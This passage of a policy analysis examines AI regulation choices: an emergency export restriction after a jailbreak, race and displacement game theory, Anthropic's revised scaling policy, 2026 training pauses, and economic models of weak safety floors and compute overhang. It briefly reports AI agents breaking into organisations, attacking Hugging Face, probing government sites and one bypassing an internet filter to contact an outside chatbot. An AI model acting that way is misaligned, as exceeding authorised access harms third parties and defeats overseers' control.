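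The decision should also be judged by what officials could have known on the first evening. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of the model's cyber abilities, a pause of two or three weeks could have prevented serious attacks. Officials had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A source told Axios that the government might not have needed export controls if such a scale had existed (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). If Anthropic follows through on both the scale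 and the promise of earlier testing, they could therefore do more for safety than the suspension.

### Governing by letter

Meyer and Sitaraman named this way of governing in *Presidential Regulation* (2025), before the dispute began. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the idea to AI and report Meyer and Sitaraman's view that governing this way is less transparent, accountable and stable than using statutes or ordinary agency rules.

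The June order fits the complaint about transparency well. The four members of Congress had to ask which law the department was relying on, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the rules did not require them to. Altman would not say what OpenAI had changed, so the public can't tell whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules.

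The policy was also unstable. Only ten days after an executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the government sent a letter demanding a licence. A developer reading the order on 2 June would hardly have expected the letter, although the two are technically compatible because the disclaimer covers only one section of the order and leaves older export laws unchanged. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile and argues that it undercuts safety efforts worldwide.

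Unpredictable orders may also make companies slower to release new models, as Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI regulation, predict in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. People who fear a catastrophe might welcome the delay, but a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. It might also become less willing to let outsiders look for flaws if one report can get its product taken off the market.

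The main argument for acting by letter is speed. The letter took effect the same evening, while Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law and the state laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish and report. The letter also covered two specific models instead of every model above a compute threshold. Mayer Brown, though critical of the legal reasoning, accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern. The department could also adjust the restriction as it learned more, restoring access for some defenders before the general public.

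Even Asad Ramzanali, who worked on technology policy under President Biden, told Axios that the administration's efforts were right in the circumstances. He said the administration had such poor options because earlier governments had failed to build a foundation of technology law.

Export law fit the problem much worse in practice than the argument suggests, because it let the department restrict users by nationality, when the danger depended on what a user asked the model to do. A statute written for AI could allow an equally fast emergency suspension, then require the government to publish its reasons, hear the company's reply and apply the same test to competitors. In its June statement, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. Kessler was sceptical and told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

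Either method needs officials who can judge a jailbreak quickly. Most of that work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, which has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out its duties under the president's AI plan.

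## What happens when only some companies or countries hold back?

The June order left Anthropic free to continue its research. If a rule stopped the research itself, the work might move to developers or countries that the rule does not bind, which is called displacement.

Sometimes cautious developers drop out, by choice or because a law applies only to them, and the rest continue. This can happen without anyone changing jobs or emigrating.

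The work can also move abroad. Existing data centres are hard to move, but a company can build its next one overseas and hire researchers willing to move there. Even if no work moves, foreign developers that never stopped may benefit.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is fairly hopeful about restraint within one country. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a March 2026 essay, he points out that governments already outlaw some research on chemical and biological weapons, and that serious enforcement usually deters people. He is less hopeful about restraint between countries, because no government has authority over them. He also worries that if democracies restrict their developers and authoritarian states don't, the authoritarian states might gain lasting military and economic dominance. He thinks people concerned with AI safety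 have often been unwilling to admit this trade-off between safety and power.

### How soon could the others catch up?

The harm from displacement depends on how careless the unrestricted developers are and how far behind they are. Suppose the careful developer from the earlier invented example, with its 10% risk of disaster, is ahead and pauses for a year, which halves its risk. If the careless developer, with its 30% risk, is two years behind, the careful one still leads and the risk falls to 5%. If the careless developer is only six months behind, it takes the lead and the risk rises to 30%.

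A developer with fewer chips can still catch up with a paused leader by finding better methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a rival with half the leader's compute would catch up in about eight months, and a rival with a tenth would take about 27 months.

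| Rival's compute compared with the leader's | Time to catch up at the central estimate | Time across the plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 5 to 14 months |
| 10% | 27 months | 17 to 47 months |
| 1% | 53 months | 33 to 93 months |

These times apply if the leader makes no progress and the rival's methods improve at the usual rate. Carlsmith expects improvement to slow if a pause leaves fewer people and chips working on AI, though AI systems that do research could speed it up. The rival could also buy more chips.

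On the central estimate, a leader with ten times its nearest rival's compute could stop for a year and still be ahead, but it would lose its lead if it stopped for three. A leader whose rival has nearly as much compute would lose its lead after even a short delay. A one-sided rule could therefore be harmless for a year but become dangerous if it lasted longer.

### A race between two rivals

How a rival responds matters as much as how fast it can move. Carlsmith imagines that your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world that follows. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the world. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between what the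 two countries want.

Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how good each world would be, so this example assumes that survival on your terms is worth 100 to you, survival on the rival's terms 50, survival on terms in between 75, and extinction zero. It also assumes that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the average value to you of each combination of choices.

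| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 35 | 50 |
| You hold back | 20 | 67.5 |

You do better by matching your rival's choice. If the rival rushes, holding back gives you a 40% chance of a world worth 50, for an average of 20. Rushing too raises the average to 35, because you have an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 50 on average, or second, which is worth 20. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50, but holding back gives you a 90% chance of a world worth 75, for an average of 67.5.

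Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each goes after the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. People more often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint to a race.

The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if joint restraint reduces the risk only to 45%. Joint restraint would then be worth about 41 to each country, but a country could get 50 by rushing while its rival held back. Both would still prefer 41 to the 35 they get from racing. With these values, the game changes when the risk under joint restraint rises above one third. The hopeful version therefore depends on researchers using the extra time to make AI much safer.

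Whether it makes sense for a country to stop first depends on which of the two games it is in. In a prisoner's dilemma, stopping alone only helps the rival, and a promise to stop is hard to believe because a country always does better by breaking it. In the stag hunt, a country does better by holding back if it is confident enough that the rival will too. In this example, it needs to be more than about 46% confident. If it valued a world on the rival's terms at 20 instead of 50, that threshold would rise to 84%, so people who most fear the rival's victory have the least reason to go first.

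A law that visibly binds one country could remove its rival's doubt about whether that country will hold back. In a stag hunt, a rival that sees the same odds with the roles reversed does better by holding back too, so the one-sided restriction leads to joint restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival rushes even though the first country is bound. One-sided restrictions therefore don't always make things worse, but other countries can't be relied on to follow the example.

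Real governments' incentives may not match those in either game. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever others do, and may not even want a joint slowdown. Each side may also believe that its own project is the safer one, though at most one can be right. But two hurried projects might be more dangerous than one, because each could fail in its own way. In this example, if a second rush raised the overall risk above about 73%, a government would do better to hold back even if its rival rushed.

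Carlsmith argues that assuming a rival will rush can be self-fulfilling, and that credible signs of restraint make cooperation more likely. Inspections could give countries some confidence that their rivals are holding back, though they are harder between rival states than within one. Carlsmith does not conclude that countries will restrain themselves without an agreement.

### Spending a lead

A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down without anyone else's cooperation. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some or all of its lead for extra precautions when very advanced AI first becomes possible. Such a pause requires no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become a permanent ban because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very clear by then, the competitor might agree to stop too.

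Carlsmith distinguishes spending a lead, which means slowing down while staying ahead, from dropping out, which means slowing down even though others will overtake you. A company with a three-month lead that spends two months on safety is still one month ahead, but if it spends six, it loses first place. He adds that dropping out may free staff and chips for safety research that everyone can use, though the company would be doing that research on models that fall further behind the frontier over time.

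A company or country that pauses alone needs a lead if it is to stay ahead. Bostrom wrote early in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was "a small number of months". He thought there might be little room for a one-sided pause if American and Chinese projects were level. Racing to build a lead also makes it harder for anyone to get one. But even a two-month lead could be valuable if, as in Bostrom's model, safety research advances fastest just after the new system is built.

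Test scores from September 2026 also suggest that first place changes quickly. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), dated 7 September, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as tied at 53. By the end of the month, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

The best open-weight models were further behind. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports Xiaomi's claim that its newest model scored 46.3 on the index, just ahead of the Chinese models GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. That puts open-weight models about 12 points behind Opus 5.5. This gap can't be converted directly into months, and the index leaves out models that companies haven't released. The lag also varies by task. In the June dispute, Anthropic said that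 an open-weight model could reproduce the attack that had worried officials.

A company with a lead might still refuse to use it to pause. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, considers the plan in which responsible developers stay ahead and stop at the last moment. Continuing might kill everyone, but pausing would certainly ruin the company's profits, and another developer might cause the disaster anyway. Dickens doesn't expect executives to weigh these outcomes rationally when they have so much to gain from continuing. He wants a pause as soon as possible, but he admits that public anger over lost jobs could make a later pause easier.

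### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained the best-known promise by a frontier company to pause regardless of what its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the company's promise to pause dangerous AI development. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining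 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

This is the displacement argument, made by a company that profits from continuing to develop AI. Anthropic offered it as a forecast, writing that the situation "has not yet arisen", and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeated those words in July. The revision is good evidence that competition can weaken a company's promises, but it doesn't show that a one-sided pause has ever made AI more dangerous.

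Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had struggled to tell when a model crossed a danger level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The federal government had also done little about safety. Finally, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND, in a report Anthropic cited, wrote that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

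The February policy replaces the old promise with two promises to delay that depend on competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
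- **All the competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The first promise commits Anthropic to give up a lead, and the second commits it to cooperate if others do, as in a stag hunt. Neither applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which may be when the danger is greatest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and concedes that it will often have to rely on its best judgement about other companies.

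The old policy may have had some of the influence that supporters of unilateral restraint hope for. Anthropic says it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the principles behind these frameworks helped inform laws such as California's SB 53. The other companies might have acted anyway, and publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. Still, the example shows that competitors don't always ignore a company that commits itself first.

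Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader quoted him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and asked where he had called the policy empty in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who had supported such policies in 2023, defended the revised version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. If so, the original promise was weaker than it looked, and competitors had less reason to rely on it.

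### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Within six months of the revision, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their work. The pauses followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.

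| Company and announcement | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks; it also halted outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training tasks |
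| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the scope of its pause. So when David Sacks told the two companies in September to slow down on their own, both had recently done so for a short time.

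Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ on what prompted it. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) points to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connects it to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

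OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August (9to5Mac), before OpenAI restarted its largest run. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August (Bloomberg). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters), two days after the incident at OpenAI. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which 9to5Google described as its new frontier model.

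Developers must have started work on these models well before the pauses, so none of this shows that the pauses helped competitors. The companies that paused some training also still released models they had nearly finished. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after announcing its pause, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days after restarting its largest run. If the pauses set these companies back, the effect would appear later, in the models that the paused training was meant to produce.

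The August pauses lasted only a few weeks and followed embarrassing security failures. They provide little evidence about a halt of a year or more, which would give competitors time to train new models and win over customers and staff. Much work also continued during the pauses, so even a competitor that gained nothing from them might gain from a complete stop.

OpenAI's September pause could be a better test, because it had no fixed end and covered more work. Reuters reported that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reports up to early October do not show that the pause had ended. Measuring its effect would require knowing when training resumed, how late OpenAI's next model was, and whether the companies that gained from the delay were less careful.

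## Can a weak rule on one part of the supply chain make AI less safe than no rule?

A rule can shift safety work from one company to another even if no company stops developing AI, moves abroad or loses to a rival. For many AI products, one company trains a general model and another adapts it for hospitals, law firms or banks. If a law applies only to the second company, the first may leave more of the safety work to it.

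Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, proved that this can make the finished product less safe than it would have been without the law. Yildirim (2026) reported that the study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. That headline is broader than the theorem, which concerns weak rules that fall mainly on the second company. Laufer and colleagues used a mathematical model because they thought it impractical to measure the effect of each possible rule, so they offer no data on how often the problem occurs.

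### A developer and a specialist

In the model, a general developer first brings an AI system up to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and can add safety but not remove it. Safety is a single number, and customers pay more for a safer product. The two companies share the revenue in fixed proportions, and each pays for the safety it adds.

Let s₀ be the safety of the system when the developer hands it over, and s₁ the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue r, of which the developer gets a share δ. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Their payoffs are

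Developer: δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Safety costs are quadratic, so each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the last. Either company can also walk away, and then both get nothing.

Before the developer and the specialist start, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's system, the finished product, or both. The specialist must meet the floor on the finished product or give up the product.

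### A floor just below the market's level

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. With no rule, each company earns 0.5 in revenue for every unit of safety it adds. Adding x units costs x², so the marginal cost is 2x, and each company stops when this reaches 0.5, at x = 0.25. The finished product therefore has a safety of 0.50. Each company's payoff is 0.1875, which is half of the 0.50 in revenue minus its cost of 0.0625.

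Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the finished product, just below its current level, and none for the developer. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 from any starting point, so it adds no safety. The specialist has to add all 0.49 itself, which costs 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, leaving it with 0.0049, barely enough to make the product worth selling. The developer also receives 0.245 but has no costs, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

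The developer couldn't have done this without the floor. The specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the developer's half of the revenue would have been just 0.125. Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's system to a base camp from which the specialist climbs. The developer can set the camp lower if the law requires the specialist to reach a certain height anyway.

In the original proof, the companies can also renegotiate their revenue shares once they know the floor. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and adds 0.245 to the product's safety, while the specialist's payoff falls to zero. The finished product's safety is still only 0.49.

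With an even split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. A developer that adds nothing receives half the floor, which exceeds 0.1875 only if the floor is above 0.375. A lower floor doesn't change what the developer does, so safety stays at 0.50. A floor of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety, because the specialist must at least match the old level. The loss in safety shrinks as the floor rises, from 24% at a floor of 0.38 to 2% at 0.49.

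A regulator could easily choose a floor in this range. One natural way to write a first standard is to set the minimum slightly below what companies already do, so that most of them pass.

### When a floor backfires

The theorem covers any revenue split that gives both companies a share. If costs rise with the square of the safety added, and customers pay for safety, some safety floor on the specialist will make the product less safe than having no rule. Any floor that does this is below the safety level the product would have reached with no rule.

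In the proof, the floor is only slightly below that level. If the developer lets safety fall to the floor, it loses very little revenue but saves much of its own spending on safety. In the example, it loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. If the floor is close enough to the old level, the saving is always larger than the loss. Laufer and colleagues expect the proof to work almost unchanged if costs rise with the cube or a higher power.

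The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue, so the problem is worst when specialists have little bargaining power. With the same costs as before, a developer that gets 20% of the revenue adds nothing if the floor is between 0.45 and 0.50, while one that gets 80% cuts back if the floor is between about 0.30 and 0.50.

A floor can also make some products less safe but not others. In one of the paper's examples, a single developer supplies three specialists, and a floor on the specialists makes two of the three products less safe. Adding a floor on the developer prevents this and makes the least safe product safer than it would be without regulation.

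The model described so far simplifies a fuller one in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak floors still backfire in the fuller model if the companies would invest in both without regulation, as long as improving one doesn't make the other too expensive. Weak floors don't backfire when they bind only the developer, but they can when they bind both companies. In the simpler model, for example, if the developer must reach 0.10 and the finished product 0.45, the developer cuts its contribution from 0.25 to 0.10 and the product's safety falls to 0.45.

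A floor can reduce safety only if companies were already providing some. If customers pay nothing for a certain kind of safety, companies that care only about profit won't provide it, and a floor can't make them provide less. A hospital will pay for a chatbot that gives accurate medical advice. It may pay much less to reduce the chance that someone uses the underlying model to make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be strangers. The theorem therefore fits ordinary product faults better than catastrophic risks. But developers take some voluntary precautions against catastrophe, and they might cut these back if a law made someone else responsible.

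The laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois bind developers, so they are not the kind of rule that backfires in this model. A law that regulated only how hospitals or banks use AI would be much closer to that kind.

### Why both companies might want a stricter rule

Suppose the regulator instead requires 0.50 from the developer and 1 from the finished product. Each company then adds 0.50, and safety is twice what it would be without regulation. Each company gets half of the revenue of 1 and pays 0.25, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

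Both companies gain from these levels, but without a law, a promise to reach them isn't enough. Suppose each promises to add 0.50, and the developer goes first and keeps its promise. The specialist's payoff is 0.25 if it keeps its promise too, but 0.3125 if it adds only its usual 0.25, so it breaks the promise. This leaves the developer with 0.125, less than if they had made no agreement. A developer that expects this won't add 0.50.

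This is a prisoner's dilemma between a supplier and its customer. Regulation solves it as a commitment device, which makes a promise believable by removing the option of breaking it. The table shows the results of several rules when the companies split the revenue evenly. Except for the 0.49 floor, the rows with a floor on only one company are new cases calculated with the model's formulas.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of the product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
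|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict minimum safety standard for the finished product alone makes it just as safe as strict standards for both companies would. But the developer does only enough to keep the specialist from dropping the product, and takes all the profit, so any unexpected expense would make the specialist drop it. In this example, raising the standard keeps the rule from making the product less safe than no rule would, and adding a standard for the developer keeps the specialist in business.

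Laufer and colleagues also prove that moderate floors can help both companies however they split the revenue, as long as each gets some. To achieve this, the regulator raises the developer's level slightly above what it would choose without a rule, and raises the finished product's level by twice as much. In the example, if the developer's floor is always half of the product's, both companies do better than with no rule as long as the product's floor is below 1.5. If it is above 2, they would lose money and abandon the product.

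The study suggests that some companies may ask for regulation because it makes their business partners more reliable, not because it raises rivals' costs. However, the AI companies that asked for common rules in September 2026 mainly wanted to bind their competitors, and the study's model has no competing developers.

The model does not support a full ban either. A ban would leave no product whose safety could be compared, and both companies would earn nothing. The harm from a weak rule on one company is an example of the second-best problem, in which correcting one fault but not another can make things worse. The remedy in this model is a stronger rule that covers both companies.

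### A model in which a weak floor changes nothing

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak floors. It models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and such mistakes cost the agency money. The agency can reduce them by paying for extra safety training or by paying the provider more for a safer model.

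If the legal minimum is below the level of safety the agencies would choose, nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose each agency wants its chatbot to reach a safety level of 100. The agency makes up whatever the provider doesn't contribute, adding 60 if the provider contributes 40 and 90 if it contributes only 10. A legal minimum of 80 gives the provider no new reason to contribute less, because the agency would have made up the difference anyway.

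The two models differ because they make different assumptions about the cost and value of extra safety. In Tsoy's model, each extra piece of training data costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so an agency keeps buying data until it reaches a target. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist's costs start again from zero at the safety level the developer reached, and every unit of safety earns the same revenue. The specialist therefore adds the same amount of safety whatever level it starts from, until a floor forces it to add more.

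Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier study's simpler cost assumptions and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining among the companies that use the AI. The cost assumptions alone seem enough to explain why the weak floor has no effect. Which cost assumptions are more realistic probably depends on the fault. A travel agency can test its chatbot on questions about cancellations and keep correcting it until it is good enough. It is much less able to repair a deeper flaw in a model it can reach only through the provider's servers, so it might only add a few filters.

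In Tsoy's model, a safety floor above the agencies' own target makes the chatbots safer, and the provider contributes at least as much as before. But complying costs the agencies money, and some may stop using AI if the floor is too high. The regulator can instead audit the provider and require it to meet a minimum level of safety. This never makes the chatbots less safe while the provider stays in business, but too strict a rule could drive the provider out of the market.

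A moderate requirement on the provider can even raise the total profit of the provider and the agencies. Suppose an improvement costs the provider 5 and is worth 1 to each of ten agencies, for a total benefit of 10. If the provider can collect only 40% of each agency's gain, it gets back 4 and doesn't make the improvement. A rule requiring the improvement would leave the provider worse off by 1 and the agencies better off by 6 in total. Tsoy also discusses subsidies for safety work, which would avoid the provider's loss but need public money.

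Both models therefore give a regulator some reason to put requirements on the general developer. They predict different amounts of harm from a weak rule on the developer's customers.

### Rules on openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) covers a related question, how much of an AI system its developer makes public. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but governments and companies disagree about what counts as open. In the paper, a developer chooses a level of openness between 0, where it doesn't release the model, and 1, where it publishes everything. The regulator sets a threshold, and a developer below it pays a penalty.

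A more open model is cheaper for a specialist to improve, but the specialist pays more of the cost of running it. The developer saves on running costs and gains reputation, but gives up some fees. Qiu and colleagues find that the model's initial performance determines whether a higher threshold or a larger penalty has more effect on the developer's decision. Without regulation, developers generally prefer to keep their best models closed, because they can sell them without a specialist's help.

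A low threshold can't make the developer less open in this model if the revenue split stays the same and the developer still releases its system. The penalty makes only the choices below the threshold less attractive, so a developer already above it has no reason to become less open. The rule also doesn't require the specialist to make up for what the developer holds back, the requirement that caused the backfiring in the safety model.

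A stricter threshold can also achieve less than an easy one if the penalty doesn't rise with it. Suppose a developer earns 10 from a closed model, 8 from one that is open enough to meet an easy threshold, and 5 from one that meets a hard threshold. The penalty for a closed model is 3. With the easy threshold, the developer opens its model, because 8 is more than the 7 left after the penalty. With the hard threshold, it keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, because 7 is more than 5. This can't happen in the safety model by Laufer and colleagues, which assumes penalties large enough that every company either complies or leaves.

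Even a rule that made developers more open could raise or lower the risk of harm. Publishing a model lets outsiders look for faults, but it can also make the safeguards easier to remove.

Qiu and colleagues also describe a study by Xu and others in which partial openness leaves developers, specialists and customers worse off than no openness at all. Specialists who enter the market early hold back their improvements to compete better with later entrants, which makes the products worse. The middle option is worse than one of the extremes here, but the losses are in performance and profit, not safety.

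### Rivals, newcomers and catastrophe

The safety model by Laufer and colleagues and the openness model each have only one general developer, with no rival at the frontier to take that developer's customers and no way for a newcomer to enter the market. They therefore can't show whether a rule would entrench incumbents, or whether a careless developer would overtake a careful one.

Tsoy's main model also has only one provider, but an appendix sketches a version with several. Competition lowers the fees providers can charge, but under the appendix's assumptions it doesn't change how much they invest in safety. The appendix also covers possible newcomers and open-weight models that companies can use without paying a provider.

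A strict audit is riskier than Tsoy's main results suggest when an open-weight model is available. Suppose the audit drives the paid provider out of the market, and the travel agencies switch to an open-weight model that nobody audits. If the provider had been doing more safety work than the agencies would do for themselves, the agencies' chatbots end up less safe than with no rule. Tsoy does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from combining the results on strict audits and open-weight models. A weak rule on the provider would not backfire through this kind of displacement.

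None of these models includes catastrophic risk. Tsoy explicitly excludes it and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. A catastrophe would harm many people who never bought the product and could also harm rival companies.

A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn models both competition between AI companies and the risk of catastrophe. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the companies in the model race to build AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. As more companies join the race, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the danger rises.

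In this race, a company can sometimes gain by committing to caution. If its rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, and all may be better off. Anthropic expected nearly the opposite when it dropped its promise to pause alone, because it thought the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A law could make a commitment more believable than a company policy, which the company can revise. But rivals would still have to slow down in response, as the model predicts.

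A weak rule on specialists might look worse if the models of backfiring, which cover a developer and its customers, were combined with the race model, which covers competing developers. A developer that could leave safety work to its customers might use the freed staff to build its next model faster, and its rivals might then feel pressure to do the same.

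## Does limiting only large training runs cause a sudden jump later?

A limit on training can also cause harm after it ends. Suppose a law forbids very large training runs for two years and restricts nothing else. Chipmakers keep selling faster chips, companies keep building data centres, and researchers keep finding methods that get more out of each operation. Nobody can use these improvements to train a larger model, so they accumulate. When the law expires, developers can use two years of progress in their next training run. This stock of unused hardware and methods is called an overhang, and Karnofsky saw it as one of the dangers of a partial pause.

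### Two years of progress at once

A worked example shows how large an overhang could be. Researchers often combine improvements in chips and methods into one measure, effective compute, which counts the operations a model would have needed with today's methods. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. Suppose the largest chip clusters also become 2.5 times as powerful each year. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year (3 × 2.5), or about 56-fold in two years.

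The table sets today's largest training run at 1 and shows the largest run that developers could do under different rules.

| Rule for two years | After one year | Just before the rule ends | Once it has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 56 | 56 |
| No run may use more operations than today's largest | 3 | 9 | 56 |
| No new training runs | 1 | 1 | 56 |

Developers reach 56 in every row, so the final model is no more powerful with a halt than without one. But the halt removes the steps in between, when researchers could have found the faults in one model before anyone built the next. A cap on operations removes fewer of these steps, because developers can still use better methods as they discover them. When the cap ends, the jump is about 6-fold instead of 56-fold.

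The growth rates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues, cited by Carlsmith, estimate that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, which means that methods improve 3.3 to 28 times in two years. For hardware, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) cites a trend in which the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or 16 times in two years. Much of that growth came from larger budgets. The computing power that a fixed sum buys doubled only about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.7 times in two years. Multiplying the two low figures gives an overhang of about 6 times, and multiplying the two high ones gives about 450 times.

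### A fixed cap gets weaker

The same progress in methods also makes a fixed cap less effective over time. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a run at the cap can do after two years what would have taken 9 times the compute at the start. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to cut the cap to a ninth of its original level over those two years. The range from Ho and colleagues puts the required level anywhere from a third to a twenty-eighth of the original, so the regulator would have to guess.

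Breaking the rule also gets cheaper. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs a little over $200 million. After two years of better methods, a developer could get the same capability for about $25 million, even if chip prices didn't fall. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that a growing overhang lets more people reach the forbidden level and gives each of them more to gain by going past it.

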